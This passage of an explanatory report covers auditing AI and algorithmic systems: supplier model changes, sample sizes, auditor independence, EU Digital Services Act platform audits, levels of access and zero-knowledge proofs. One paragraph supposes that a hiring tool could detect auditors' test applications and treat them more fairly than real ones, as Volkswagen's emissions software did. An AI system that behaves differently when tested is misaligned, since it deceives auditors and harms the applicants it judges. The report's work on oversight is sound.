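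The auditor can avoid the false disparity by calculating the gap within each year and then averaging the yearly gaps, giving more weight to years with more data. She should still publish each year's figure, because an average can hide a trend. Barcelona's pooled ratios, for example, did not show how much the gap had narrowed by 2022.

An auditor can reasonably combine several years of data if she knows that the system's version, threshold and use stayed the same, but she should start a new series if any of them changed. A test that finds no change in the gap is not enough reason to pool the years. Both yearly figures are uncertain, so a change between two years is harder to detect than a gap within one. Detecting a two-point change takes about 6,400 people per group in each year, and a service with that many applicants does not need to pool.

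### When the supplier changes the model

Many organisations now build tools on a language model that runs on its maker's servers. If the maker changes or withdraws the model, a tool can behave differently even though the organisation has changed nothing.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated the same audit over 13 months. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. Each run had 5,400 queries. Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Its overall pattern of preferences had changed significantly. The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names had disappeared.

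None of these changes was significant on its own when Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the 5,400 queries, which is the stricter and better test. The evidence for a change therefore comes from the combined pattern. The 2025 records also do not show which model actually answered.

The replacement models all favoured elite universities too, but in different ways. With DeepSeek's old model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding than other founders, and those who were funded got about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

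A yearly audit could easily describe a model that nobody has used for months. Providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In both cases where Facchini could compare the stated notice with the actual notice, the provider had promised six months and gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one model to its successor under the old name, and announced this in a changelog.

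The study concerns investment, not hiring, and a preference for elite universities is not in itself unlawful. But its practical advice applies more widely. It recommends using a fixed version where the provider offers one, recording which version answered each request, and treating notice that a version will be withdrawn or its requests redirected as a reason for a new audit.

The most useful precaution is a fixed set of test applications. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 women's applications through the old and new versions of its screening system before switching. The old version shortlists 80 and the new one 60. This difference would not be statistically significant if the two versions had screened separate samples, but because the applications are the same, the auditor can count individual changes. Suppose 25 women lost their place and 5 gained one. If the update were equally likely to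 move a woman onto or off the shortlist, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1 in 3,000. The auditor would then run the same test on men's applications to see whether the new version is harsher on everyone.

The employer should save the old version's answers, since the supplier may soon withdraw that version, and rerun the set of applications every few weeks in case the supplier changes the model without notice. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. Running each application several times reduces this noise, but 1,000 applicants run five times each are still a sample of 1,000.

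A bias found in one version of a system is a good reason to look for it in the next, since the bias towards elite universities appeared in every model. A clean result is much weaker evidence about the next version, because retraining could introduce a new bias.

### What no sample size can settle

With a million people per group, a gap between rates of 10.0% and 9.9% is statistically significant, but a court is very unlikely to treat it as a particular disadvantage. A gap that lowers women's chances by a fifth usually isn't significant with 500 people per group, yet it may matter a great deal in law. Statistics can estimate the size of a disparity, but legislators, regulators or courts have to decide how large it must be to require a justification.

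Singh and colleagues let the auditor decide how large a gap to tolerate, and suggest that she might base it on the gap that existed before the system was introduced. This is a fair way to test whether the software made things worse. But it would be dangerous as a legal standard, because an employer that had always discriminated would be allowed a large gap.

The law also has to specify who bears the risk of too little data. Cen and Alur compare a test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. A small sample protects the employer if the auditor assumes that the tool complies until she can show otherwise, but it counts against the employer if the employer has to show that the gap is below a set limit.

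An auditor who examines more decisions still learns nothing about people who never entered the system. If a tool requires a video interview and many deaf applicants give up before recording one, the selection rates may look equal among those who finished. The auditor would have to count how many people abandon each step, compare the applicants with the local workforce, and ask people why they did not apply.

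## Who audits, with what access, and what follows

A well-chosen sample is of little use if the auditor cannot get the records or nobody has to act on the result. The table shows who checked the system in each case and what a bad result led to. It also includes the yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

| Case | Auditor | Who pays | Interval | Main evidence | Pass mark | After a bad result | Truly periodic? |
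| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, or a notified body for some | Provider | Mostly once, before release | Documentation and tests | The Act's requirements | Correction before release | No |
| Dutch probation score | Justice inspectorate | The state | Once, seven years after adoption | Code, documents, interviews | Published formulas and the law | Repair, then a pause | No |
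| US prison score | Contracted consultants | Justice Department | Yearly by law | Prison and arrest records | None | Corrected scores, but racial gaps remain | Yes, until 2024 |
| New York hiring tools | Hired firm | Employer or vendor | Yearly | Selection or scoring rates | None | Publication | For some employers |
| Barcelona's employment agency | Head of an audit firm | EU research project | Once, over five years of data | Candidate records | None | Recommendations | No |
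| Meta's housing adverts | Hired firm | Meta | Four months | Counts of advert displays | Yes | Explanation, then possible court action | Yes |
| UK police face recognition | Laboratory, university, data regulator | Public bodies | Irregular | Test walks, documents | Guideline on false alerts | Recommendations, and a pause in Essex | No |
| Large platforms under the DSA | Hired firm | Platform | Yearly | Documents, some tests | Compliance with each duty | Published response, possible investigation | Yes |

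Audits recurred in four of these cases, and each time the audited organisation, its supplier or its own department paid for them. Bodies with fewer ties to the system's owner, such as the Dutch inspectorate, mostly audited only once. Money is probably much of the reason, because a yearly audit is a permanent cost. Legislators would rather have companies pay it than the public, but the auditor then depends on a client that may prefer a mild report.

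### Four kinds of auditor

When a deployer audits itself, its staff know the system, hold the data and can repeat a check every month, and its managers can switch the system off the same day. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. Staff who know the system may also lack statistical skill, as the South Wales officer's review of false alerts showed.

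A hired firm may have the skill to audit an AI system, but its access depends largely on its client's cooperation. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York's hiring audits, found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law requires employers, but not vendors, to arrange an audit, so a vendor that holds the data has less reason to help. The study also found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

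Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, defend hired audits, which some of them carry out themselves. They accept that the client may pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor. Government selection would probably reduce conflicts of interest the most, because an auditor has less reason to please a client that can't hire or dismiss it.

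A public body may have legal powers to demand files, and it does not rely on the organisations it audits for future contracts. Its independence is less certain when it audits another part of the same government. Limited capacity is often the bigger problem. The Dutch inspectorate studied four algorithms in about ten months. At that pace, one team would need about 90 years to study the 433 AI systems that Dutch government organisations reported in 2024.

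Journalists and campaign groups can audit AI systems without permission and choose their own questions. ProPublica, an American news organisation, analysed COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues count this among the incidents that led to wider calls for AI audits. But outsiders usually cannot compel anyone to hand over records, and they may need a grant or an editor's interest to repeat a test.

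Lam and colleagues say that tests done without adequate access have exposed flaws, but they do not count them as audits in the conventional sense. This distinction matters little to the people affected, because such tests can still lead to rulings. Global Witness had no special access to Meta's systems when it tested them by buying job adverts, which led two equality bodies to rule against the company.

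### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The Commission designates a service as very large when about 10% of the EU's population uses it each month. Many of these services use AI to recommend posts, select adverts or remove content. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, so the audits will now cover a chatbot.

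The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and a firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years (Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The firm must also commit not to sell the platform related services for 12 months after the audit. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), require the platform to verify the firm's independence before hiring it.

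These rules also address two problems that came up in other cases. Each audited period must start no later than the end of the previous one, so a platform cannot leave several months unexamined. The platform must also give the auditor access to data (including personal data), staff, algorithmic systems and test environments, a requirement that would greatly help New York's auditors.

For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". She needs reasonable assurance, which the European Commission describes as a high but not absolute level of confidence. Comments may suggest improvements but may not concern compliance. For instance, a platform that fails to tell users how to appeal cannot receive "positive with comments" for that duty.

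### How the auditors examine risks to rights

Articles 34 and 35 require each platform to assess every year the "systemic risks" its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights, and to reduce those risks. The auditor then checks whether the platform has done so.

Suppose a platform's moderation software wrongly removes posts in Arabic more often than posts in German, which affects both free expression and non-discrimination. An auditor could test whether the platform's precautions work by drawing 500 removed posts in each language, having speakers of the language judge them again, and comparing the error rates. She could not learn this by checking only whether the platform's risk assessment has a chapter on discrimination, a scoring method and a matching list of precautions.

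In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, auditors mostly took the first approach. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score its risks, but apparently did not determine for itself what the risks were. Yet the Commission's rules require auditors to analyse whether a platform's precautions are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and effectiveness is hard to judge from paperwork.

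Auditors often used the platform's own criteria. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law and added management's definitions of vague terms, and the contract ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. An auditor working this way might also have accepted 30 days. The Commission's rules are partly responsible, because they require auditors to base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible metrics, since auditors must assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it.

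EY also stated that it gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn contained similar statements. Readers will learn very little from such reports about whether a recommendation algorithm discriminates.

### Results of the latest rounds

The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points.

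The 19 negatives sound worse than they are, because one negative conclusion is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. Only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative. If an audit covers 70 duties and each has an independent 6% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.94^70 ≈ 99%

A platform that sends some notices late can therefore get the same overall verdict as one that has ignored discrimination. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative:

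| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify and assess risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences them, such as recommendation algorithms (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were much more willing to fail platforms on concrete procedures. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must tell them promptly what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. On this duty, 43% of the conclusions were negative, up from 15% the year before. The duty bears directly on the right to an effective remedy, so hired auditors do find some failures that matter for rights.

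Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, by KPMG staff in Compact, reports "measurable improvements in compliance". The improvements may be real, but KPMG is one of the auditors, four services were new in the second round, and one of the most critical auditors had lost its client.

Platforms had not yet published all their third-round documents by 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to check ages across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites, and FTI rejected that reasoning. A paid auditor can therefore tell its client twice that it is breaking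 the law, but Pornhub did not change its position after the first finding.

### X changes its auditor

FTI was also the critical auditor in the first round, when it audited the social network X. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, moderation and advertising influenced the risks. X declined to follow the recommendations on its risk duties and hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. In that round, X received no negative conclusions on any individual duty.

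BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA. The argument is also weak in practice, because an auditor could give a conclusion based on the evidence she has and note that the Commission may know more. Withholding the conclusion leaves a gap in the audit where the regulator already suspects a breach.

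Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and some other EU laws require it. Albert objects to the timing and the choice of replacement. Under the Commission's rules, an auditor should use information from earlier audits when planning her own. A stricter rule could require her to report on every negative finding her predecessor made, so that a platform could not escape a finding by changing firms.

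There is little competition among auditors. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act, and Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms. Standards also vary. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight audits of the duty to let influencers declare their advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour, but all of them found the platform compliant.

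The Commission defends the audits on the grounds that they can detect problems early and are only one of several sources for regulators. Holznagel, one of the critics, values them for revealing internal benchmarks, such as Facebook's 72 hours, that outsiders would not otherwise have known. He mainly proposes that auditors stop skipping duties under investigation and explain what they think the law requires. Neither change would need a new law.

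### What each level of access reveals

The DSA gives auditors very broad access. Most auditors have less, and what they can see limits which breaches they can find:

| Access | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Different treatment of test cases that differ in one characteristic | A missing legal basis, or what staff do with the output |
| Operating records | Disparities among the people the system judged, and changes over time | Anything nobody recorded |
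| Documents and staff | A missing legal basis, data kept too long, officials who copy the score | Faults that nobody in the organisation has noticed |
| Code and model | Wrong formulas, forbidden inputs, hidden rules | Unfair use of a correct program |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access, meaning that they can submit cases they choose and see the outputs. With this access, an auditor can test a hiring system with paired applications, which separate the system's effect from that of the recruiters and applicants. The company can keep its code private, and the auditor can repeat the test on competing products or on next year's version.

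But Cen and Alur do not consider outputs sufficient in every case. Outputs cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they may not provide the evidence a victim needs in court. Testing outputs can also miss rare faults that someone reading the code might find in an afternoon. If a tool mishandles one combination of characteristics in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random test cases all miss it is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

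A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A hiring tool could in principle detect an auditor's test applications and treat them more fairly than real ones. To rule this out, the auditor would have to compare the test results with operating records or inspect the version in use.

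Even with good access, the auditor has to decide whether to run her own tests or check the client's. Lam and colleagues prefer checking the client's, because it is efficient where the client has an internal audit team and because an auditor may not judge her own tests impartially. They acknowledge that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. For rights audits, it seems best for the auditor to check all the client's tests and repeat a few without saying in advance which ones.

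Companies object that deeper access exposes trade secrets, and access to records exposes personal data. Both concerns are reasonable, since a firm that audits one hiring tool may also work for its competitors, and a benefit claimant's file can contain bank statements and health records. Cen and Alur add that EU regulators may process personal data only where necessary and proportionate.

These concerns justify controlling access more than refusing it. An auditor can work on the company's premises, see codes instead of names, and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the DSA, the regulators receive the full report, and the platform may remove confidential information only from the published version.

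### Proving a result without showing the model

A more radical solution from cryptography is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Ana would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Ben ends up convinced but still does not know which ball is which colour.

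An audit of a hiring tool could work similarly. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties the vendor to one version of its model. The auditor sends 2,000 test applications, and the vendor returns the results with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced them. The auditor's computer checks the proof without receiving the model.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains the mathematics. Software rewrites the model as a series of additions and multiplications and encodes the steps in a polynomial. The auditor's computer then checks the polynomial at a few random points. If the vendor cheats at any step, its polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. With a degree of one million and about 10^76 points to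 choose from, a false calculation has practically no chance of passing.

Researchers have built a system that proves facts about a model's training without revealing the training data. Another lets more than a thousand participants submit encrypted entries, which anyone can use to verify a fairness measure.

A proof can cover only a precisely defined computation. It can show that the tool shortlisted 8% of the women in a file, but not that the employer had a good reason. It also does not show that the file is genuine, so a vendor can delete awkward applications beforehand and still produce a valid proof about the rest.

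It also does not show that the employer uses the same model on real applicants. For that, the vendor would have to prove live decisions too, and proving every one would take a lot of computation. The auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample. If the vendor secretly used another model for 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge proofs mainly for audits on demand, and discuss sampling and secure hardware as alternatives that need less computation but give weaker guarantees.

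Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore most useful when secrecy is the only obstacle. They would have helped with the undisclosed ranking rules of Barcelona's recruitment platform, but not with the search filters that nobody recorded.

### What follows a bad finding

Publishing the results is the mildest consequence of an audit. New York's law relies on it almost entirely, and *Auditing Work* argues that this is a mistake because the law does not stop employers from using biased tools. Someone who needs a job can hardly avoid every employer with a low impact ratio. But publication makes other consequences possible, since regulators, journalists and rejected applicants can act only on results they know about. Lam and colleagues add that if auditors keep their methods secret, the public has to trust the auditors instead of the company, and will soon want them audited too.

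Fixing the problems an audit finds requires a deadline and someone to check the fixes. Under the DSA, a platform has a month to respond to its auditor's recommendations. It must either carry them out or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. X's refusal shows how much discretion this gives platforms. The next audit should test each fix.

Suspending a system protects people it has not yet been used to assess. Suspension works best if the organisation has already planned a substitute, which the Dutch probation service had not. A contract or policy could list in advance the findings that trigger a suspension, such as a wrong formula in a score that affects someone's liberty.

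Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission imposed the first one, €120 million, on X in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. The Commission has to make its own findings, so an audit does not automatically lead to a fine. On 3 December 2026 it published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The risk from these adverts had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. EY's first audit of Facebook reached no conclusion on the relevant duties because the Commission was investigating them.

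Large fines give companies more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Legislators can counter this by punishing concealment more heavily than a bad audit result that the company reports and corrects.

Redress is the weakest part of almost every case. Fines do not go to the people the system harmed, and correcting the formula helps only people scored afterwards. The best example of redress is the US prison bureau's rescoring of people whose risk level was wrong. In the example of the city's housing benefit score, redress would mean finding the 100 women whose payments the city wrongly froze, telling them what happened, and repaying any costs such as late fees on rent. The city can do this only if it has kept the records, so any serious finding should come with an order to preserve them.

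### Whether audits legitimise harmful systems

Critics say an audit can do harm by making a bad system look respectable. Verma and colleagues quote a description of auditing as turning untrustworthy practices into something "that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". Albert fears that even a critical DSA audit can entrench a checklist of documents and controls at the expense of real accountability. A police force might likewise answer objections to scanning crowds by pointing to equal error rates across groups.

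A shallow audit can also have legal effects. In Connecticut, for example, a shallow bias test submitted as evidence might help an employer defeat a rejected applicant's justified claim. The applicant would then be worse off than if nobody had tested the hiring tool.

Defenders reply that without audits there is no evidence to act on. The Dutch probation service used its score in every advisory report for seven years without a proper audit, so the score seemed legitimate without one. Much of the critics' own evidence comes from audits. Holznagel and Albert could criticise the platforms' auditors because the DSA required the audit reports to be published, and FTI's findings about X remain public even though X has replaced FTI.

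The reply is convincing for audits that publish their evidence and can fail a system. It is much less convincing for a "passed" certificate without figures, because nobody can use it to challenge the system. Auditors could reduce the danger by stating next to the verdict what they did not examine. For police cameras, they might state that the audit tested the software's accuracy but not whether the police were justified in using it.
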